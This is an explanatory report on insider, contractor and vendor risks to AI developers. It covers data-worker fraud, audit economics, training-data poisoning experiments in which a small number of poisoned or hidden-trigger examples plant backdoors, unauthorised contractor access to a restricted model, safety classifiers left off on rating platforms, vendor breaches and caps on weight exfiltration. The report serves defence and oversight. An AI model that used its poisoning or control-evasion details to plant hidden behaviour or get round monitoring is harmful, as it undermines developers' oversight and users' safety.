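One reason so much money still went missing may be that the auditors mostly found procedural faults, not proof of theft. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some replaced one form of corruption with another. Data workers might adapt in the same way. If a developer checks only for chatbot-written text, a lazy worker can write careless answers by hand.

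Olken also tried to get ordinary villagers to watch the officials. Sending hundreds of invitations per village raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but the total amount missing hardly changed. The invitations reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up about three-quarters of spending. Olken attributes the difference to workers having a strong reason to make sure they get their own wages, while everyone can leave checking the materials to someone else.

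Data workers are in a similar position. They notice at once if a supplier underpays them, but they gain little by reporting that a colleague's work is fake. Many couldn't tell the client even if they wanted to, because they don't know who it is. Katya, the Mercor worker whose managers spoke only of "the client", didn't know which developer to warn. Hiding the client's name protects its secrets but keeps it from receiving the kind of tip that exposes more fraud than anything else. A supplier could fix this with a reporting address that forwards messages to the unnamed client.

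Much of the money that buyers lose doesn't go to criminals. In *Active and passive waste in government spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) compared what Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods. They call waste active if the official who decides on the purchase benefits from it, for example through a bribe, and passive if the official doesn't, as with red tape.

The two kinds of waste look the same on an invoice, but a national purchasing agency gave the economists a way to separate them. Officials who overpay because a supplier bribes them have a reason to avoid the agency, since they would lose the bribes, while officials who overpay through inefficiency do not. If the bodies with the highest costs are the most likely to use the agency, inefficiency is the better explanation. On this reasoning, the economists attributed 83% of the estimated waste to inefficiency, the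 passive kind.

Developers probably also lose more to vague instructions and hurried buying than to bribery, but the Italian figure may not apply here because it comes from goods that are easy to compare. A researcher who pays $2,000 for a task instead of $200 may be taking a kickback, negotiating badly, or buying a task that is ten times as hard to build.

### When researchers do the buying

Some researchers sign contracts directly with data start-ups, which allows a start-up to reach $10 million in annual revenue fairly quickly, according to The Information. A single researcher's order can therefore be a large part of a young company's sales, which gives the company a strong reason to please that researcher.

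Large companies usually divide a purchase among several people, so nobody can send money to a friend's firm without help. One person asks for the goods, another compares offers and chooses the supplier, and a third confirms that the goods arrived before the accounts department pays. A researcher who picks a start-up, agrees on the price and judges the data does all three jobs. Buying this way may also skip the checks on who owns the supplier and how secure its systems are. Without a central record, nobody notices when two teams pay very different prices for the same thing.

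ACFE lists an unusually close relationship with a vendor or customer as a warning sign of fraud, and the median loss in cases with that sign was $300,000. The sign is less useful when a developer buys training data, because a researcher who builds training tasks with a start-up has good reasons to talk to its staff constantly.

There is also a case for letting researchers buy data, since they know what the model needs and a purchasing officer can't tell a good chemistry problem from a bad one. Central offices don't always get better prices, either. Bandiera and colleagues found that Italy's central administration paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies. A developer could let researchers choose and judge the data while someone else compares prices, checks the supplier's ownership and approves payment. A central data team like OpenAI's makes this division easier. The developer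 could also require researchers to declare any shares they hold in suppliers.

All of this shows that there is an opportunity for kickbacks, but not that anyone has paid one. The evidence of false work by the people who produce the data is much stronger.

### Chatbots doing the human work

OpenAI's suppliers have removed contractors for using AI to do work that humans were supposed to do. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. One document indicates that such projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity"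 of the work.

The interviews are anonymous and few, so they don't show what share of the work is fake. But the response from Mercor, the supplier that employed two of the contractors, supports the main point. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes experts immediately once it confirms they have broken this rule.

Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast completion. These reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to translate or correct their own comments. The rules also forbid AI detection programs as unreliable. Reviewers must judge by the overall pattern and must not tell workers what made them suspicious, because that would help workers hide their AI use.

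When most workers are honest, even a fairly good reviewer will wrongly accuse many of them. Suppose chatbots wrote 50 of 1,000 submissions, and a reviewer correctly flags 80% of these but also flags 5% of the human work. The reviewer flags 40 fakes and about 48 honest submissions, so more than half of the accusations are false. Looking at many submissions from the same worker before deciding greatly reduces this problem, which is a good reason for the rule about overall patterns.

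AI-generated text isn't always harmful in training. Developers produce a great deal of it themselves, choose the best, and know where it came from. They lose that control when a worker secretly uses a chatbot. The developer then pays for human judgement but gets the habits of an existing model, including habits it may be paying to remove. The International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) cites research in Nature which found that careless use of AI-generated text can remove information from a model's training data. It adds that the contractors' accounts don't prove that this has harmed OpenAI's models.

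Workers can also pad their hours, for example by leaving a task open during lunch. They can trade or lend accounts too, so that someone with a medical degree passes the supplier's interview and someone without one does the work. Lending an account harms the data and gives an unvetted person access to the client's instructions. Both practices resemble older kinds of payroll fraud, but there is little public evidence of either in AI data work. ACFE found payroll fraud in 10% of its cases, with a median loss of $63,000, but those cases mostly involved ordinary employers who could see their staff.

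### Pay, cancellations and surveillance

How workers are paid affects how they cheat. Contractors who earn a fixed sum per task make more by finishing quickly, and the quickest way to finish is to use a chatbot. Hourly pay removes that reason to hurry, but it lets contractors earn more by overstating their hours. If the supplier sets a target number of tasks per hour to prevent this, contractors again have a reason to use a chatbot. Hourly pay can be quite good. Katya first clicked on an advertisement offering at least $45 an hour, and the International Business Times mentions reported pay of more than $50 on some assignments.

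The work is also very insecure. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Katya, who had lost a marketing career partly to AI and was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. The first project stopped two days after Katya joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. When Mercor offered another project, it scheduled the introductory meeting for a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after Katya signed the contract. Katya accepted and worked until too tired to continue, fearing that this project would disappear too.

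Cancelling projects like this gives workers less reason to be honest. A worker who expects a job to end in a few days has much less to lose by cheating than one who expects it to last a year, and may rush to earn as much as possible before it ends. Guaranteed minimum hours, or priority for future projects after good work, would give contractors something to lose, but would also reduce the flexibility that the supplier's customers pay for.

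Suppliers rely more on surveillance, such as the monitoring software that Katya had to install. In October 2026 the privacy group Noyb was filing complaints about how Scale AI's platform Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026). Monitoring can probably catch a worker who pastes in chatbot answers on the same computer, but not one who reads them off a phone. It also creates recordings that can be stolen, as the Mercor breach showed.

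Workers who feel no loyalty to a client may also be more willing to reveal its secrets. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) draws on leaked instruction guides, internal Slack channels and the rating system that contractors use to judge ChatGPT's answers. There was a good public-interest reason to publish, since users may not know that people read their conversations. But a competitor could obtain the same files from the same kind of source without OpenAI finding out.

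### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting training examples to give a model a hidden or harmful behaviour, whereas most workers who cheat don't care what happens to the model. A hidden behaviour planted this way is called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker wanted. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because testers are unlikely to type the trigger by chance.

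In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that a percentage of the training data is the wrong measure of such an attack's size. Researchers used to rely on this measure, and it was reassuring because even 0.1% of the data for a large model is an enormous amount of text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These were meant to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

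The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A larger collection of clean data therefore doesn't protect a model by diluting the poisoned documents, and it gives an attacker more places to hide them.

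Developers get most of the text for this first stage of training from the public web. Bought data usually enters later, when the developer turns the model into an assistant, so a second set of experiments matters more here. Souly and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests, mixed with poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally.

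The results have important limits. The largest model the researchers trained was far smaller than today's frontier models. They tested simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether any would survive the full safety training that a commercial model receives. They name outside contractors as a possible route for such an attack, but note that its practicality "is less well studied".

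A single contractor would find it fairly hard to supply 250 documents if each task were substantial. At three hours each, 250 tasks would take 750 hours, or nearly 19 weeks of full-time work, and projects like Katya's first one end within days. A contractor doing short tasks could reach 250 much sooner. The figure of 250 comes from one experiment and does not establish that a developer is safe below that number.

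A developer might test each supplier's batch by training a small model on it and checking whether the model misbehaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which this test would fail. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, made for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never did so on the comparison prompts.

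The clean lists had made the hidden lesson stronger. Clarke and colleagues suggest that they did this by separating the name Michael from the task. Every list in the first batch has both, so that batch alone doesn't show which one the German goes with. The second batch has the same task without Michael and without any trace of German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The same 5,000 examples can therefore look harmless when a developer tests them separately and still create a backdoor in the finished model.

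The effect wasn't limited to German. In another experiment, training on examples that rewarded cheating had little effect on the model's other behavior by itself. After the researchers added clean examples, the share of misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model was given the instruction used in the poisoned examples, but did not rise under a normal instruction.

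Most of these experiments used small models, and the effect appeared only when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. Unrelated instruction data did not produce it on its own. But a developer that buys similar tasks from several suppliers could create this resemblance by accident, so it should test a new batch as part of the full mixture. Chinese developers do something close to this when they judge suppliers by training with and without a batch. These ablations measure general quality, though, and would miss a backdoor unless someone tried the trigger.

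More generally, harmful training data can pass a developer's safety screening.

At least one data worker has admitted to sabotage. A contractor who had rated answers for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose and otherwise chose at random. The contractor was trying to make models worse in general, not to plant a backdoor, and doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people rate answers too. Nobody has confirmed the account or measured an effect. Public reports are a poor guide to how often poisoning happens, because a successful backdoor would be hard to notice and a developer that found one might not announce it.

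A single dishonest rater can do only limited damage if several people rate the same answers. Suppose seven people choose between two answers, the majority decides, and each honest rater picks the better answer 80% of the time. Seven honest raters get the right result about 97% of the time. If one of the seven always picks the worse answer, the group still gets it right about 90% of the time, and the saboteur soon stands out for disagreeing with the others. Paying several people to do the same work is affordable for quick ratings but not for a practice task that costs $2,000 to build, so one person's work on such a task often goes into training with only a reviewer's approval.

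### How many checks are enough

A back-check independently repeats a sample of someone's work to see whether they reported it truthfully. For data, this could mean asking a second radiologist the same question, or calling the first one to ask how they reached their answer. The checker should not depend on the supplier. Reviewers who work for the supplier may be honest, but their employer loses money when they reject its product.

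A simple formula gives the chance of catching something. If a share *q* of the items is fake and a checker examines *n* items at random, the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one fake is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of the items are fake, a developer that checks 299 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. The size of the batch hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. If 250 items in a million are poisoned (0.025%), the developer needs about 12,000 checks for the same chance of finding one. The table also shows how the results change if the checker recognises only half of the bad items, and how much the checks would cost if each took an expert one hour at $50.

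| Share of bad items | Checks for a 95% chance, if the checker recognises every bad item | Cost of those checks | Checks for a 95% chance, if the checker recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $1,500 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | $15,000 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $150,000 | 5,990 |
| 0.025% (250 in a million) | about 12,000 | $600,000 | about 24,000 |

A large developer could afford even $600,000. Recognising the poisoned items is the bigger difficulty. A second expert can often tell that a medical answer is nonsense, but nobody reading the number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment would find anything German about them. Adding more checks won't help if the checker can't recognise a bad item.

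A developer that finds one fake still has to find the others, so it needs a record of who made each item. It can then examine everything else by the same worker. The record also lets it check a sample of each worker's tasks. Checking five tasks has a 97% chance of exposing someone who fakes half of their tasks, but only a 41% chance if they fake one in ten. At $50 a check, five checks on each of 10,000 contractors would cost $2.5 million, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day.

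Random checks also deter cheating. If a developer announces that it will check 5% of all tasks, a worker who fakes 20 tasks has about a 64% chance that at least one of them will be checked. A worker whom the supplier removes loses all future pay from the project, so for most people faking tasks isn't worth the risk. The officials in Olken's villages knew about the audit before they spent the money, which suggests that announcing the checks matters.

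A saboteur cares much less about future pay than a fraudster does, so the threat of removal is a weak deterrent. Checks stop sabotage only if they find the poisoned items before the developer trains on them. Developers can make sabotage harder by limiting how much of a dataset any one worker supplies and by comparing each worker's output with that of others on the same task. They can also keep older versions of the model so that, if they discover poisoned data later, they can retrain from a version that was not trained on it.

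## How contractor accounts open restricted models and customer data

Data workers need accounts to do their jobs, and misuse of those accounts can do more harm than bad work. A rater who pastes in a chatbot's answers wastes some of the developer's money and lowers the quality of its data, but the same rater may also have a login to models the public can't use. In April 2026, a few enthusiasts in a chat group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release because it could be used to attack other people's computers.

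### The Mythos case

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic had used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic gave the model only to members of its Project Glasswing programme, who were to repair their own software first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the members, along with more than 40 other organisations.

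A handful of people in a private online forum began using the model the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, on 21 April, citing documents and an unnamed source. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) notes that the group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. There is therefore little doubt that the group had access to the model, but how it got in is less certain, because that account comes mainly from the source, who took part.

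An extract from Bloomberg's report, posted on the technology site Slashdot, describes the steps the group took. The group meets in a channel on Discord, a chat service, to hunt for information about unreleased models, and it runs bots that search sites such as GitHub for details that developers have left publicly visible. The source had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that evaluates the models. The group still had to find the new model, so it made an educated guess at the model's online location based on the format Anthropic had used for earlier ones, which it knew from material leaked in the Mercor breach.

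The source said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage, and had kept to tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. Nobody outside the group has publicly confirmed either statement.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic made this statement at the start of its investigation and did not mention the main loss. It had restricted the release of Mythos Preview to control who could use the model, and that control had failed even if nobody had entered its internal network.

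Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, contains what is probably the company's own account of the case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic received an outside tip in April and then found that a few people working for its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its application programming interface (API), through which other programs send requests to a model. The contractors used the key on models outside their assigned work. This access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

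Anthropic's account matches the Discord case on the month, the model and the two weeks, but differs on how the contractors got access. Bloomberg's source described existing permissions and a lucky guess, while Anthropic describes a flaw and a key. Both may describe one event, or two groups of contractors may have reached the same model in the same month, which would be worse. In either case, the weeks before the 90 minutes matter more than the 90 minutes themselves, because Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outsider and its own monitoring had apparently missed it.

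David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group got in.

### Using a model and holding its weights

A person who uses a model through an account sends text to machines that the developer controls or rents, and receives text back. The developer can record each request, block it or cancel the account, which leaves the user with only the answers already received. A thief who has copied the weights needs costly hardware and skilled engineers to run them, but can use and alter the model for years without the developer being able to cut off access. The Discord group had only account access, so Anthropic could end it.

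Even brief access to a restricted model can do lasting harm. A user who finds a flaw in a bank's software with the model's help still knows about the flaw after the account is closed. Someone with enough access can also train a different model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A few people building websites could not have collected nearly that many exchanges.

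A single stolen key can allow a great deal of use, though. In March 2026 attackers stole a key belonging to the evaluator METR and used about $600,000 worth of AI credits (The Hacker News, 2026). The key worked only on public models, and METR (2026) believes that no sensitive information leaked, so the loss was mostly money. The theft of a similar key to a restricted model would be more serious. Glasswing members paid $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, a restricted model. At that price, $600,000 would have bought 4.8 billion tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word).

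Contractors may also use a model with fewer safeguards than the one paying customers use. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are programs that read conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable would-be weapon makers it plans for.

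Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message sent in this period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search was thorough, so the result is fairly reassuring, although it depends on a model recognising dangerous questions. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February risk report, and it has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

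Some contractors need a less restricted model, as some of OpenAI's outside testers did, and raters who teach a model when to refuse have to see bad answers. This justifies turning off blocking for particular projects, but the developer should still record who asked what, because those records matter more when less is blocked.

### Vendors that hold data and keys

Some vendors have no access to a model but hold information about its users. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how visitors used the website where programmers manage their API accounts. In November 2025 an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported customer records. According to OpenAI's notice of 26 November, the records could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. They did not include chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI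 stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing the security of its other vendors.

The stolen list was still useful to criminals because many of the people on it controlled API keys. A fraudster who knows someone's name, employer and account number can write a convincing fake message from OpenAI. Mixpanel detected the intrusion around 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November, so for about two weeks OpenAI could not tell customers exactly what to watch for. OpenAI could have reduced the damage beforehand by giving Mixpanel a random number for each visitor instead of a name and email address, since an analytics tool can count clicks just as well with either.

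Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for other companies, held more than contact details. In October 2026, an intruder used its internal credentials to reach its customers' data. The case did not involve a frontier developer's weights, but it shows how much an intruder can reach through one vendor.

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the companies' public statements. Fireworks discovered the misuse on 6 October. The intruder had reached secrets that customers stored with Fireworks, including API keys. On 7 October someone used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor. Uber's alerts did not fire, and it cut the connection after hearing about the problem on 9 October. If Fireworks had cancelled every credential and called every customer on 6 October, Uber might have lost nothing.

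The path through Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had more steps. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of traces, or records of what its coding agents had done. Some traces still contained credentials, and these led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Cursor's extension marketplace served the tampered version for about 11 hours on 29 October, so programmers who had never heard of Fireworks could have installed it.

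Notion, which makes note-taking software, reported that the exposed data included customers' conversations with its AI assistant. Fireworks notified Notion on 2 November, almost four weeks after first finding the intruder. A second incident may explain part of the delay. On 24 October an attacker reached Fireworks' development machines through the cloud company that hosted them, and more customer data was affected. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

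Fireworks also first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. Its 9 November update then said that datasets and "incomplete model weights" had been accessed for a limited number of accounts. Early statements like the first one are often honest, but they cover only what investigators have found so far. Anthropic's first statement about Mythos deserves the same caution.

### Intrusion, bribery and conviction

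Okta, whose software manages logins for thousands of companies, outsourced some of its customer support to a firm called Sitel. In January 2022, the extortion gang Lapsus$, which four years later claimed to have Mercor's files, took control of a Sitel support engineer's computer. Okta at first said that up to 366 customers might be affected. Its final investigation found that the intruders had controlled the computer for 25 minutes, viewed two customers' accounts and failed to reset any passwords. The engineer was not involved in the crime, and the support account's limited permissions kept the damage small. The delay in telling customers did them more harm, since most learned of the intrusion only in March, when Lapsus$ posted screenshots.

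At Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, criminals bribed support agents outside the United States to copy customers' names, addresses, identity documents and balances. They then used the details to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. The company announced the breach in May 2025 after receiving a demand for $20 million, which it refused to pay. The breach affected 69,461 people, and Coinbase estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million. Reuters reported that one agent, who worked in India for the outsourcing company TaskUs, had photographed a work screen with a personal phone. The agents' accounts worked as intended, since they needed the data to answer customers' questions. Coinbase was vulnerable because criminals would pay a lot for the data compared with what the agents earned.

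In 2013, while working for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton at a National Security Agency office in Hawaii, Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. He did so because he believed the agency's surveillance was wrong, not for money or a free look at new technology. Higher pay would not have stopped him, and neither did the threat of prison. He had been at Booz Allen for less than three months, but had earlier worked for the agency through Dell. A US appeals court later ruled that the mass collection of phone records he had revealed was illegal, and many people regard him as a whistleblower. A contractor who believes that a developer is hiding a dangerous result could reason the same way. Access controls would slow that person down, but a trusted channel for reporting the problem might remove the motive.

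### How much of the risk comes from outsiders

Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that a third party was involved in 30% of breaches, twice the previous year's share. Security companies quote this figure most often. The report covers 12,195 confirmed breaches, most of them between November 2023 and October 2024.

Verizon counts a breach as involving a third party if a vendor lost data it was holding for a client, if an attacker came in through a vendor's connection, or if an attacker exploited a flaw in software that the victim had bought. The Mixpanel and Sitel cases would both count, but so would a breach through a firewall that the victim had failed to update. The 30% therefore includes many breaches that contractors didn't commit. Verizon records the culprits separately, and business partners are a very small share of them. The sample consists of cases that investigators,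 insurers and public agencies chose to contribute, so part of the increase may come from better records or from a few attacks with many victims.

A developer's own employees can usually reach more than a contractor can, and they have more time to take it. In a case that involved no vendor, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time Ding was discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and setting up another. Once, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as though Ding was at work. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

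Other cases rest on allegations made in lawsuits. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. The following month Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale employee who had moved there, alleging that the employee had taken more than 100 documents about customers. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's secrets.

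No good public count shows whether employees or contractors are more likely to steal from a frontier developer. Employee thefts may be easier to find in court records, because a company can identify its own former staff and sue them, while a vendor may quietly dismiss a worker. The two groups carry different risks. Employees typically know more and have passed stricter background checks. Contractors are more numerous, stay for less time and answer to another company, which may not report a problem promptly. A developer should therefore set controls according to what an account can reach, regardless of who employs the person using it.

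### Which control breaks which step

Least access means that an account can open only what its current task requires. In the Mythos case, correctly guessing the model's location was apparently enough to open it. This suggests that the system checked whether the user was allowed to work with Anthropic's models, but not with that one in particular. If it had checked each account against a list of people approved for Mythos Preview, the guess would not have opened the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* makes a similar criticism, that vendor environments restrict a model less effectively than technical controls do.

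The same principle applies to data. Mixpanel could not have lost email addresses if OpenAI had never sent them, and Cursor's stored traces would have been less useful to an intruder if they had not contained credentials. Applying the principle takes administrative work. If contractors change projects every few days, as Katya did at Mercor, someone has to update their permissions just as often, and a hurried manager will be tempted to give everyone access to everything.

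Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, and the user or program then has to prove its identity again. They would have helped most in the Cursor case, because an expired key in an old trace no longer works. LiteLLM's publishing passwords, by contrast, never expired. Expiry does little to stop someone who is entitled to a new credential each morning, such as the Coinbase agents, or an intruder who controls the machine that requests new credentials.

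A device check allows a login only from a computer that the company manages. If the Discord group shared the contractor's login, a device check would probably have kept the other members out. Companies can similarly limit a vendor's key to the vendor's network. David recommends this for every key a company gives to a vendor. This limit might have stopped the intruder who read Uber's data, depending on where that person connected from.

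These checks fail when the attacker is already on an approved machine. Lapsus$ operated the Sitel engineer's real computer, and the October attacker who reached Fireworks' development machines was inside the vendor's own systems. Device checks are also hard to apply to gig workers, who mostly use their own laptops. A supplier can give them a virtual desktop (a remote computer shown in a window) and prevent files from leaving it. That would make it harder to copy a rubric but wouldn't stop anyone from photographing the screen, as the TaskUs agent did.

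Logging doesn't block anything, but it can shorten a breach from weeks to hours if someone reads the logs. The client needs access to them too, because a vendor may notice strange activity later or prefer to investigate before admitting a problem. Anthropic had no logs on its contractor platforms for 11 months. In the Mythos case, comparing contractors' activity with their assigned work might have been enough to detect the problem, since a contractor assigned to rate answers from one model had no reason to be building websites with another.

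Some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, 50 questions about a network may look like preparation for an attack even if each one looks innocent. ai.rud.is (2026), a security blog, reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this reason. It also reports that Anthropic caught several attacks through compromised accounts or keys only by looking across requests. But keeping records longer also puts customers' private conversations at greater risk of theft, as the Notion case illustrates.

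Developers also have to close the accounts of people who leave. Bloomberg's source had done contract work for the company that supplied the access, but the published report doesn't make clear whether that work had ended. If it had, closing the account promptly would have stopped the incident at its first step. The payment company Block faced this risk in December 2021, when a former employee downloaded reports about customers of its Cash App service. Block later contacted roughly 8.2 million people.

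Data suppliers have an unusually large number of leavers. Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors at a time. Assuming the average contractor stays for 60 days, about 500 leave each day. If the supplier takes a week to close an account, about 3,500 former contractors can still log in at any moment. Closing accounts on the same day would reduce that to 500 at most. The supplier knows who has left before the developer does, so the safest arrangement is to link their systems and automatically close the contractor's account with the developer when the supplier ends the contract.

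A client also needs a way to cut off a whole vendor. Uber severed its connections on the day it heard from its vendor, but a company that doesn't know which keys it has issued could take much longer. David advises companies to practise this before they need it. A developer that depends on one supplier for an important training run may hesitate to disconnect it because of a rumour, and a rehearsal would at least show what the developer would lose by doing so.

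### What a security certificate shows

Customers usually ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report rather than inspect these controls themselves. In the report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's security controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests samples to judge whether the controls worked over a period, often three to 12 months. ISO 27001, a common certificate, shows that a company has an organised process for finding and managing security risks.

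A good Type 2 report is useful because it can show, for example, that an auditor checked 25 people who had left the supplier and found that it had closed 24 of their accounts on time. The audit also makes a company write down its rules and keep evidence that it follows them. But the supplier pays the auditor and chooses which systems the audit covers, and the report may leave out the supplier's own vendors. The report covers a past period, so it can't rule out a mistake made last week. It also doesn't show whether a particular client's key gives access to too much. Cursor's key to its stored traces could have been a problem even if Fireworks had passed every test.

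Security certifications can also be unreliable. LiteLLM had obtained its certifications with the help of Delve, a start-up that sells software for passing security audits. TechCrunch reported accusations that Delve had misled customers with fabricated evidence, which Delve denied. The attackers got into LiteLLM through a compromised scanner and passwords that never expired, and a genuine certificate would not have stopped them by itself. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* repeats an allegation that fake credentials from Delve caused the breach, which mistakes the certification for the cause. An honest auditor might have noticed the passwords, but only if the audit covered the system that published LiteLLM's software.

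A developer can learn more from a supplier's full audit report than from the badge on the supplier's website. The report lists the systems the auditor examined, the tests that failed, and the controls customers are expected to run themselves. If the supplier's workers use unreleased models, the developer could also ask for a current list of everyone who can log in, which no standard certificate provides, and compare it with its own records.

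## Cloud providers that hold the weights and own shares

Many people who can't log in to a model could still reach its weights. A cloud provider's staff don't need an account with the developer, because they run the machines that store the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build competing models and own shares in the developers they host, so a developer often stores its most valuable file, the weights, in a competitor's data center.

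### From storage to the chip

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum. No single AI chip has enough memory to hold it, so the developer splits it across several. A popular model runs on many such groups of chips, often in several countries, and each group holds a complete copy.

Before use, the provider stores the weights file encrypted, so a thief who takes a disk can't read it. Anyone who controls the key still can. Many cloud customers leave the key in the provider's own key service and trust its rules to keep employees out. A developer can instead keep the key on its own premises in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device. The provider's storage administrators can then copy or delete the file but not read it.

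To load the model, a server fetches the file over an encrypted connection and decrypts it, because chips can't run a large model on encrypted numbers at a useful speed. The weights pass through the server's main memory into the memory of the AI chips. An ordinary rented machine runs under the provider's hypervisor, a program that divides one server among several customers and can read its main memory. An administrator who can alter the hypervisor could therefore copy the decrypted weights. Providers restrict such access. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can log in to them, and an outside security firm reviewed the design in 2023.

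The weights stay in memory for as long as the server answers requests, perhaps for weeks. A hacker who breaks into the serving program during that time has to send a terabyte out of the data centre. At ten gigabits a second, a common speed in data centres, that takes about 13 minutes. But a server that produces 10,000 tokens a second needs to send out only about 40 kilobytes of text a second. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabit a second, roughly three times what the answers need, copying the weights takes 93 days. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic in this way. The cap works well against a remote hacker but not against the provider, which owns the network and can plug in another cable.

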